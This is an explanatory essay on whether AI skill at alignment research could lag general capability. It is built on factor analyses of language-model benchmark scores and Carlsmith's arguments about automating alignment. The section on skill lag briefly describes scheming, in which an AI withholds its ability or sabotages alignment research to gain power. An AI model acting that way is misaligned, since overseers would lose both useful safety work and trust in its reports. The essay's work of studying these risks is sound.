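# General capability factors in AI benchmarks and whether alignment research skill could lag behind

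## The question and the argument from benchmark correlations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. One benchmark may contain several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, and another may contain broken programs for the model to repair. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Developers and outside testers have run many language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code) on many benchmarks. The results can be arranged in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A model that does well in one column tends to do well in most of the others. Statisticians summarise such patterns with latent factors, which are unobserved quantities, inferred from the correlations, that account for scores on several benchmarks at once. In language models, one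 latent factor often accounts for most of the differences between models. It is called a general factor if higher values of it go with higher scores on all or nearly all the benchmarks.

The regularity matters for AI safety because AI companies want AI systems to take over a growing part of AI research. Much of that research makes AI systems more capable, while alignment research tries to make them reliably do what they are meant to do and to check that they do. If AI skills all rise together, AI should become good at alignment research at about the time it becomes good at AI research in general. But if alignment research skill can lag behind, there may be a period in which AI systems greatly speed up the building of stronger AI while doing little to help keep it safe.

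### What alignment research consists of

Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. In one experiment, researchers found that fine-tuning language models on insecure code made them markedly misaligned. Other teams have tested whether auditors can find an objective hidden in a model, or whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a stronger system. Researchers also write essays and formal papers about what an agent is, how an AI system might come to deceive its makers, or what a sensible overall safety plan would look like.

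In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts this work by how people can tell good research from bad. The easiest work to judge has a numerical measure of success. In general AI research, the standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text, which a change to the training method either lowers or doesn't. Alignment research has such measures too. For example, a researcher might try to reduce how often a model cheats on programming tasks by bypassing the tests meant to check its code (a form of reward hacking), and could mostly judge the result by comparing the rate before and after the change.

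Carlsmith uses the term "normal science" for work that resembles biology or physics, which can't be judged by a single number. Readers of the experiment with insecure code, for example, have to decide whether the researchers ran it soundly, which of several explanations fits the behaviour, what each explanation predicts and what to try next. New data constrain these judgements, and other people can check any mathematical proofs. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of judging such work. He adds that alignment experimenters are unusually well placed compared with other scientists, since they can inspect and alter the inside of a model and run their tests at computer speed.

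Conceptual research is research that people must judge mainly by argument, because neither experiments nor proofs settle it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last and the record of progress is weaker. Writing the safety case for a new and more powerful AI system is an alignment task of this kind. The writer has to combine test results, theory and assumptions into one judgement of risk, and a bad mistake may leave no chance to try again.

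Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how it can be judged, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great deal of conceptual thought, but Carlsmith does not count it because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Research can also move from one category to the other. In 2018, proposals to have AI systems debate a question before a human judge were arguments that nobody could test well. With stronger models, researchers can run the debates and count how often the judge reaches the true answer.

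General AI research relies heavily on clear metrics and includes a fair amount of normal science, so it has much in common with experimental alignment research. It differs most from conceptual alignment research, which is also the part Carlsmith worries most about automating. He reports meeting people who think only conceptual work matters and others who think it hardly matters. He guesses that building a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, will take a good deal of conceptual work, but that building an AI able to do alignment research at the level of the best human experts probably requires no major conceptual advance that experiments cannot check.

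Automated experimenters could then help with the remaining conceptual work, for instance by testing methods that let people judge work outside their own expertise. As one test, he proposes keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use that AI to reproduce them.

### Why a late arrival would matter

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help researchers build more capable ones. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help them handle the stronger ones that follow. The danger is that the capability loop could speed up while alignment still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow by comparison.

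Suppose, as an invented example, that AI makes general AI research ten times faster, but alignment research doesn't get the same boost until a year later. In that year, developers make ten years of progress at the old pace, while alignment researchers make one. For alignment researchers to make up the missing nine years at the new speed, developers would have to pause for about eleven months. If the lag were one month, the pause would be under four weeks.

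So a longer lag requires a longer pause to stay safe, and Carlsmith doubts that the world can manage long pauses. If only short pauses are possible, he regards safely automating alignment research as central to the chances of a good outcome.

### Skill lag and slower progress

The skill lag is the time between AI reaching a set standard in general AI research and reaching the comparable standard in alignment research. Carlsmith uses a demanding standard in which AI safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls such an AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), after a 2022 proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The comparable standard in general AI research would be matching the best experts in that field. A lower standard, such as saving a competent researcher half her working time, might well give a lag of a different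 length.

Alignment research can also fall behind when AI systems have the skill to do it. A company may have AI that is fully able to do the research but devote too little computing power, staff or time to it. An AI system might also withhold its ability or sabotage the research as part of a plan to gain power. Carlsmith treats this danger, known as scheming, separately from a lack of ability. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that progress on automated alignment depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold the work back more than a shortage of intelligence does.

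A rough way to distinguish a lack of skill from other causes of a shortfall in alignment research is to imagine the same AI system doing both kinds of research willingly, with the same computing power, staff and time. Any shortfall that remains is due to a lack of skill.

Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and AI systems generally do better at tasks that developers have put effort into. Weak incentives can therefore cause a real skill lag if a company neglects alignment research when it trains its models. They can also slow the research without a skill lag if the company trains a skilled model but doesn't use it for that work.

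### The argument in four premises

The argument from benchmark correlations is only about skill. The version below is reconstructed from partial statements, because none of the works discussed in this section sets out the whole argument.

1. A few latent factors, often a single general factor, explain most of the variance in models' benchmark scores.
2. The same pattern will hold for skills that nobody has yet measured, and for future models.
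3. Skill at alignment research depends on the general factor as strongly as skill at general AI research does.
4. Skills that depend on the same factor reach a useful standard at about the same time.

Therefore a large skill lag is unlikely.

Premise 1 describes score matrices that already exist. Variance measures how widely the models' scores spread, and a factor explains much of it if each model's standing on that factor is enough to reconstruct most of the scores. This finding covers the benchmarks people happened to run and the models they ran them on. It could hold even if none of those benchmarks included a task like a month of alignment research and none of those models were strong enough to replace a research team. Premise 2 extends the finding to both that kind of task and that kind of model.

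Premise 3 narrows the argument from skills in general to general AI research and alignment research. A skill can correlate strongly or weakly with the general factor. If general AI research correlated strongly with it and alignment research only weakly, a model's general capability would predict its ability at general AI research well but its ability at alignment research poorly.

Premise 4 infers timing from correlation. The argument works only if models become useful for both kinds of research in the same year, and someone can question that while accepting that stronger models are better at both.

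The conclusion allows for a short lag, where "short" must be judged relative to the speed of AI progress at the time, as the invented example shows. It also does not establish whether anyone will use the skill, or whether the AI systems that have it deserve trust.

### Published statements that come close

A forum comment from 2024 is the closest thing to a short version of the argument. It appears under *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024), a post that announced a team at the AI company Anthropic to look for failures in the company's own alignment techniques. One participant had complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was decent at programming but terrible at philosophy, and so sped up AI progress much more than it sped up alignment.

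Another participant replied that most capabilities work and most of the alignment work they cared about were machine learning research, with only small differences between them, so language models should be about equally good at accelerating both. They expected models to be somewhat worse at mathematical theory, though it was not clear to them that the gap would be large in future. They estimated that 60 to 90% of the conceptual work that interested them most was communication, where models could in theory be quite useful, but they called the models of the day "pretty worthless" for the thinking itself. This argument is based on the similarity of the daily work rather than on benchmark correlations, and it supports premise 3 only for experimental research.

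Carlsmith bases a related hope on evaluation. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate sciences such as biology, and to do so they will have to learn to judge research that no single metric captures. He argues that once AI does top-level work in those sciences, there are grounds for optimism about alignment research too. He also expects that AI systems capable of escaping human control would be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts. But he notes that companies may automate AI research first and reach biology only when little time is left, or with far more powerful systems that are more likely to scheme. His argument links alignment research to science in general, whereas the skill lag compares it with AI research in particular.

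*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues against a stronger claim, the "big" version of automated alignment. According to this version, a lack of AI capability is what limits the productivity of alignment research, so productivity will grow alongside the risks from more advanced AI. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

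*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* examines how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. Around half of the benchmarks it examined correlated highly, including tests of truthfulness. Tests of bias correlated much less, and tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, correlated negatively. Most of these benchmarks measure how a model behaves, not how well it does research, so the result is at best indirect evidence about alignment research skill.

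In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski reported an experience that suggests the opposite. When he asked language models for help with programming, they might produce junk code, but he could point out the faults until it worked. When he asked about his own kind of safety research, which is mathematical and philosophical, he got "garbage": the models agreed with whatever he proposed and summarised his points back to him. This puzzled him because both tasks involve turning an informal description into a formal one.

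The evidence is thin and old. *LLMs for Alignment Research* rests on one researcher's impressions, mostly of versions of Claude before Claude 3. Demski acknowledges that he may be a worse programmer than safety researcher, which would make him easier to help with code. He and the commenter both found the models of early 2024 close to useless for conceptual thinking, but they disagree about how much of alignment research consists of it.

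## How a general factor is extracted from benchmark scores

Psychologists developed the methods behind premise 1 to study people. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman argued in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* that a single general factor, now written as *g*, explains why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

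*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 50%. To apply the same methods to AI, researchers treat each language model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

### From a score matrix to a first component

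The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises all the variance in a score matrix with as few quantities as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the steps for language models.

The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. If models average 60% on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 75% gets a standardised score of 1.5. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, so a hard benchmark on which all models score between 2% and 8% counts as much as one on which they score between 20% and 90%.

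Next, the analyst correlates every pair of columns. Ten benchmarks give a ten-by-ten correlation matrix, with 1s on the diagonal because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. The rest of the calculation uses only this matrix and no information about what the benchmarks test.

The analyst then finds the weighted sum of standardised scores that has the widest spread across models, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a wider spread. The second component is the weighted sum with the widest spread among those uncorrelated with the first, and the process can continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.

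The list of weights **w** solves the equation R**w** = λ**w**, where R is the correlation matrix. Multiplying **w** by R scales every weight by the same number λ, so **w** is an eigenvector of R and λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the variance of the component. Because each of the K benchmarks has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to K. The first component, with eigenvalue λ₁, therefore explains a share λ₁/K of the total variance.

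A benchmark's loading is its weight multiplied by the square root of λ₁. It equals the correlation between the benchmark and the component, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the component explains. Some authors call the weights themselves loadings. Krakauer, for example, gives loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks, which seem low for a first component that explains 90% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of 5). Multiplying them by the square root of 4.50 gives correlations of about 0.93 to 0.98.

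### A worked example with six benchmarks

Suppose five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming all correlate 0.8 with one another. By symmetry, the first component gives them equal weights. Each row of the correlation matrix contains one 1 and four entries of 0.8, so the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The total variance is 5, so the component explains 84% of it, and also 84% of the variance in each benchmark, since all five are alike.

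A sixth benchmark might test how well a model judges research proposals. If it correlates only 0.3 with each of the other five, adding it raises the first eigenvalue slightly to 4.33, which is about 72% of the new total of 6. The original five benchmarks each have a loading of 0.91, so the component explains about 83% of the variance in each. The sixth has a loading of 0.41, so the component explains only about 17% of its variance.

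The 72% figure is the average of the six separate shares, so five high values can outweigh a low one. A researcher could accurately report that one component explains nearly three quarters of the differences between models, even though it leaves 83% of the differences in judging research proposals unexplained.

Even 17% overstates how well the other benchmarks predict the sixth, because the component is computed partly from the sixth benchmark's own scores. The average of the other five correlates 0.33 with the sixth, which explains about 11% of its variance. This is closer to the case of alignment research, where people want to predict a skill from benchmarks that don't include it. A high total explained variance is evidence for premise 1, but premise 3 depends on the particular skill's loading.

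### Shared variance and what is unique to each benchmark

PCA makes no distinction between what benchmarks share and what is peculiar to one of them. Factor analysis does. It is a model of where the scores come from, and with one factor it has the form

standardised score = loading × factor + unique part.

The unique part is specific to one benchmark and is uncorrelated with the factor and with the other unique parts. It contains random error, the effects of quirks such as an unusual answer format, and any skill that only this benchmark tests. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) points out that PCA amounts to the same equation with the unique part set to zero. Any benchmark quirk then ends up in the capability estimates.

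In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The five similar benchmarks in the example correlate at 0.8 with one another, so each has a loading of √0.8, or 0.89. The sixth correlates at 0.3 with each of them, so its loading is 0.3 / 0.89, or 0.34. Squaring the loadings gives the shares in the last column below.

| Variance explained | PCA, five benchmarks | PCA, six benchmarks | Factor analysis, six benchmarks |
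|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks together | 84% | 72% | 69% |
| Each of the five similar benchmarks | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| The sixth benchmark | – | 17% | 11% |

*A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* notes that the two methods often produce similar results in practice. Here they nearly agree on the five similar benchmarks but differ much more, in relative terms, on the sixth, where factor analysis attributes 89% of the variance to the unique part. With only one benchmark of this kind, nobody can tell how much of that 89% is a separate skill and how much is noise. A second benchmark of the same skill would help, since the noise in the two should be uncorrelated.

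Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory analysis, the computer estimates every loading freely, and the researcher then names the factors based on the result. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which benchmarks test which skill, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the model still fits the correlations.

In an exploratory analysis with two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so analysts "rotate" the factors to get a set that is easy to interpret. Rotation can turn one large general factor and one small factor into two medium-sized ones. Two analysts can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a general factor dominates, even if their correlations are identical.

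### How many factors to keep

PCA always yields as many components as there are benchmarks, and most of the small ones reflect chance. An old rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep only components with an eigenvalue above 1. Since each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, a component with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single benchmark does.

Even in a score matrix of random numbers, a few columns would correlate slightly by chance, and the largest eigenvalues would exceed 1. These chance correlations are larger when the sample of models is smaller. Analysts who keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 therefore tend to keep too many.

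Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this by estimating how large eigenvalues can get by chance. As *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes it, the analyst generates many random datasets (100 in that study) with as many rows and columns as the real data and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, and keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the random average or, under a stricter rule, the value that only 5% of the random datasets exceed.

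The two rules can disagree, and researchers may also use theory to decide how many factors to extract. In *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, the fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, enough to pass the Kaiser criterion. The strict threshold from 1,000 random data sets was 1.33, so parallel analysis supported only four factors. The researchers extracted five anyway because the theory behind the personality questionnaire specified five.

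A third method is the scree test, in which the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order and looks for the point where the curve flattens. *Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of survey data, lists all three methods as popular, but of the three, it lists only parallel analysis as recommended in current methodological work.

The number of factors retained doesn't show how large the first one is. Kearns ran parallel analysis on 19 reasoning tasks and 4,395 language models and retained five factors, although the first eigenvalue was 11.70 out of 19. With thousands of models, chance correlations are tiny, so even small factors can be retained.

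Neither rule helps much in detecting a distinct skill that only one benchmark tests. In the example with six benchmarks, the second component consists almost entirely of the research proposal benchmark, but its eigenvalue is only 0.87. It fails both the Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis, since the second of six random eigenvalues averages more than 1. The analyst would therefore report a single factor. If a seventh benchmark correlated 0.8 with the research proposal benchmark and 0.3 with the rest, the second eigenvalue would rise to 1.47 and pass the Kaiser criterion. A skill is thus unlikely to appear as a separate factor unless at least two benchmarks test it.

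### A model's ability against a benchmark's difficulty

PCA and ordinary factor analysis assume that scores rise linearly with the underlying factor, but benchmark scores can't go below 0 or above 100%. If most models score near 0 on a very hard benchmark, it will correlate weakly with an easy one even when both require the same skill. These methods can therefore produce separate factors for easy and hard benchmarks that differ only in difficulty.

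Item response theory (IRT) deals with the problem by placing test-takers and tests on one scale. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. The version Kearns describes uses three numbers for each question: its difficulty, how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and the chance of guessing correctly. For a multiple-choice question with four options, that chance is 25%, and the probability of a correct answer rises from there along an S-shaped curve as ability increases.

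IRT also handles missing scores better. Computing a correlation between two benchmarks requires models that have been scored on both. IRT can connect two benchmarks that have no models in common, as long as other benchmarks share models with each of them. This matters because score matrices are mostly empty. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models score close to 100%, and few people run new benchmarks on old models.

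### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's benchmark results into a single capability score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index drew on 41 benchmarks by the time of Epoch AI's *Overview*.

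The formula is a simple form of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

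A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared prediction errors. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single estimate. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90%, because scores near 0 or 100% are weak evidence of how capable the model is. The fit does not use release dates or computing power.

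The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope, so the data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a score of 140 means only that a model is halfway between them. Other calibration points would change the scores but not the order of the models or the relative gaps between them.

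Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other quantities need not rise in proportion to the score. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

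The ECI assumes a general factor, so it can't by itself show that one exists. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, but chose it for simplicity. When they compared the fitted values with the actual scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

The residuals show where a single number predicts scores poorly. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different skills.

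### Why a specialised model can score low

Suppose a model specialised in mathematics takes four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. It scores 90% on the mathematics benchmark and 30% on each of the others. Its mathematics score alone would imply a capability of about 162, and each of its other scores about 132. The original least-squares method would give it an ECI of about 138, the value that predicts its average score of 45%. This would understate its mathematics capability by 24 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

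Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the first two keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better on mathematics than its overall record suggests. For the cybersecurity index, Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks because the general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

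These indices are unsuitable for directly measuring a skill lag because Epoch AI rescales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a sudden jump in one domain, or a company whose models go from below to above expectations, but not whether skill in a whole domain has been improving more slowly for years.

### A statistical summary or a cause

According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman had trouble saying exactly what his factor measured but thought it tapped a kind of "mental energy". Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the first component of a set of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes people to do well on all the tests. Psychologists have largely accepted the statistical pattern but still argue about its cause.

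A general factor can be compared to a consumer price index. The index summarises the prices of many goods and predicts most of them fairly well during inflation, but it doesn't cause them to rise. Wages, energy costs and the money supply do, and they may affect bread and rent to different degrees.

The first component summarizes the correlations between benchmark scores, but it doesn't show whether they have a common cause. If all the correlations are positive, the first component must have positive weights on every benchmark. Once we know that the scores rise together, finding such a component only adds a measure of how strongly they do so.

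Premise 2 requires the general factor to be more than a summary of the scores. If one underlying capacity produced the scores, and alignment research drew on it too, that would be a reason to expect progress in alignment research even though no benchmark in the matrix tests it. A factor that only summarizes the scores provides no such reason. The same correlations could come from a single capacity or from many separate influences that happen to overlap, such as shared training data and larger models.

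## What factor analyses of language models have found

Since 2023, several research groups have applied these methods to language models. Most found that benchmark scores rise together and that one broad factor accounts for a large share of the variance, though their estimates of that share range from 39% to 90%. They also describe the smaller factors quite differently. These smaller factors matter for premise 3 because alignment research might depend on one of them.

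### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language model tests. It leaves out tasks with many missing scores or no clear cognitive basis. The models date from 2020 to early 2023, range in size from 400 million to 530 billion parameters, and include many variants of GPT-3.

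Burnell and colleagues found that the correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against the number of factors it uses. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Each factor explained between 17% and 33% of the variance, and together they explained 82%. The researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

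This is closer to a general factor than it sounds. Their rotation allowed the factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The average correlation between tasks also sets a lower limit for the first principal component. With K benchmarks and an average correlation r, the first component must explain at least this share of the variance:

r + (1 − r)/K.

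With 27 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.56 between them, an equally weighted sum of the standardized scores explains 58% of the variance. The first principal component explains at least that much, so the same scores that yielded three factors would also yield one component that explains more than half of the variance.

The sample was small for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fit poorly. Its comparative fit index, which measures how well a model reproduces the correlations between tasks, was 0.70; researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced broadly the same three groups of tasks.

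Burnell and colleagues also examined instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Tuned models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). The models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the tuning may not be the cause. But the pattern is consistent with the idea that a change in training can improve one skill while harming another.

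Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and common sense, nine of them assembled from parts of a single exam collection called MMLU. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73.

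The expected model, with a general factor and four narrower ones, produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, but a one-factor model also fit badly. The final choice was a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower "group factor". The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. The group factor covered the knowledge and reading tests.

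To make this model fit, Ilić and Gignac also let the unique parts of three pairs of tests correlate, and they added one of those correlations only after a statistical check suggested it. So they partly fitted the model's structure to the scores it was meant to explain. The 66% is a fair description of this score matrix, but nobody had predicted it.

They also acknowledged that their tests were less varied than a full intelligence test for humans, which may have inflated the share. None of the tests required spatial ability. Three of the 12 tests were composites of knowledge questions that correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so the analysis practically counted one test three times.

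A model's number of parameters correlated 0.54 with its score on the general factor but only 0.11 with its score on the group factor. Scores on the group factor stopped improving beyond about 15 to 20 billion parameters.

### Forecasts from three components

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal components to forecast scores in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Their data covered publicly accessible models and standard benchmarks, with less than 1% of the scores missing. A few components captured most of the variation. The first, which they called general capability, was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

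Kearns explains that the forecasts use each model's positions on the first three components as measures of its capabilities, and an S-shaped curve to relate them to its benchmark score. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve only to low scores, then used it to predict higher ones. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or the number of parameters.

This supports part of premise 2, since a pattern among weaker results carried over to stronger ones. But the method requires some scores on the task it forecasts, so someone would have to score a range of existing models on alignment research before using it to forecast that skill.

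### Evidence from more recent models

The models in the early studies are now far behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, applies PCA to the data behind the ECI. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimates each missing score from the five most similar models.

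The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The 12 largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

A second component was borderline in the parallel analysis. It had positive weights on office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore nicknamed the component "Claudiness".

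The five models that scored lowest on the second component included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. This is possible because the component is uncorrelated with the first, so it describes a model's profile of strengths and not its overall level. Epoch AI thinks this profile matches Anthropic's known priorities, especially its focus on coding agents. The residuals that Ho and colleagues reported for Claude on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with this. The statistical evidence for a second dimension is weak, but if it is real, a company's priorities can visibly affect its models' results even after controlling for general capability.

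Epoch AI has also published rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. These compare how two benchmarks order the models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One passage on the page swaps the last two figures, and the number of benchmarks is 17 in one place and 15 in another.) Some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

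Skill in one category thus predicts skill in another almost as well as it predicts other skills in the same category. The correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI varied more. The median was 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46, even though each benchmark is part of the index.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger general factor in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

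All ten loadings were high. GPQA Diamond had the highest, at 0.943, so the factor explained 89% of its variance. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, had the lowest, at 0.768, so the factor explained 59% of its variance.

### Tests outside the usual set

A stricter check is whether scores on an unusual test also correlate with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. In the first, the model identifies the missing piece of a pattern. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any needlessly. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

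The models' average over the three tests correlated 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the image version of the pattern test correlated only 0.09 with that average. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B got 49% of the image patterns right, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. People averaged 81% in earlier research.

With only ten models, these correlations are very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, and the interval for the second from about −0.6 to 0.7. The results still show how an average can follow general capability closely while one of the tests in it does not. Similarly, an overall score for alignment research could be high even if one component, such as conceptual research, is weak.

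*CogBattery* (2026) reports the lowest share of variance for a first component, 39%. It covers 54 models from 23 families on a set of cognitive tasks, with no missing scores. Parallel analysis supported two dimensions, but only one when the analysis was limited to 12 key measures.

Random error probably doesn't explain the low share, because all but one of the reliability estimates were at least 0.869. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks the same models, and 1 is perfect. Two measures of working memory had a correlation of only 0.08 among the models, compared with 0.32 among people. Other pairs of tasks correlated more strongly among models than among people. The strong general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in language models may therefore depend a good deal on which tests they used.

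Two other papers from the summer of 2026 found a dominant factor in narrower fields. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scores 83 models in six creative domains, combining several benchmarks into each domain's score. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance, and the share hardly changed when the researchers left out storytelling.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers benchmarks of economically valuable work. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was only 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data can reach. These results show that skills within a field are correlated, but they provide little evidence about whether those skills are correlated with skills in other fields.

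### Eight skills from 44 tasks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reached a very different picture. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including reading comprehension, summarising, law, medicine and mathematics. Most of the models were fairly small, and the open ones had at most 27 billion parameters. The researchers used factor analysis and kept eight factors, which they named with the help of language models:

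- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- comprehension of long documents
- truthful instruction-following
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
- precision and fidelity to a source
- graduate-level reasoning

Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors using the Kaiser criterion and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. Both rules tend to retain small factors, and some of the eight factors are weak. For example, the strongest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor was only 0.38, for a test of recognising toxic comments, so the factor explained about 14% of the variance in that test's scores.

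They then used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each one toward a few high loadings and many low ones. *One Capability or Many?* warns against this kind of rotation when there is a strong general factor, because it spreads the shared variance over several factors that look independent.

For example, suppose three mathematics benchmarks correlate 0.8 with one another, three reading benchmarks do the same, and each mathematics benchmark correlates 0.6 with each reading benchmark. The first principal component explains 73% of the variance and the second explains 13%. If an analyst keeps both and applies varimax rotation, the result is a mathematics factor and a reading factor that each explain 43% of the variance, and no general factor appears. The eight skills are therefore not evidence against a general factor.

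Maimon and colleagues checked how stable their factors were. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared in nearly the same form, and leaving out any single task changed them very little. They also fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of later ones. The error was three to four times as large for the later models as for the earlier ones, with the largest errors in a few models. They infer that newer models mostly vary within the same set of skills, but the old factors evidently describe the new models less well.

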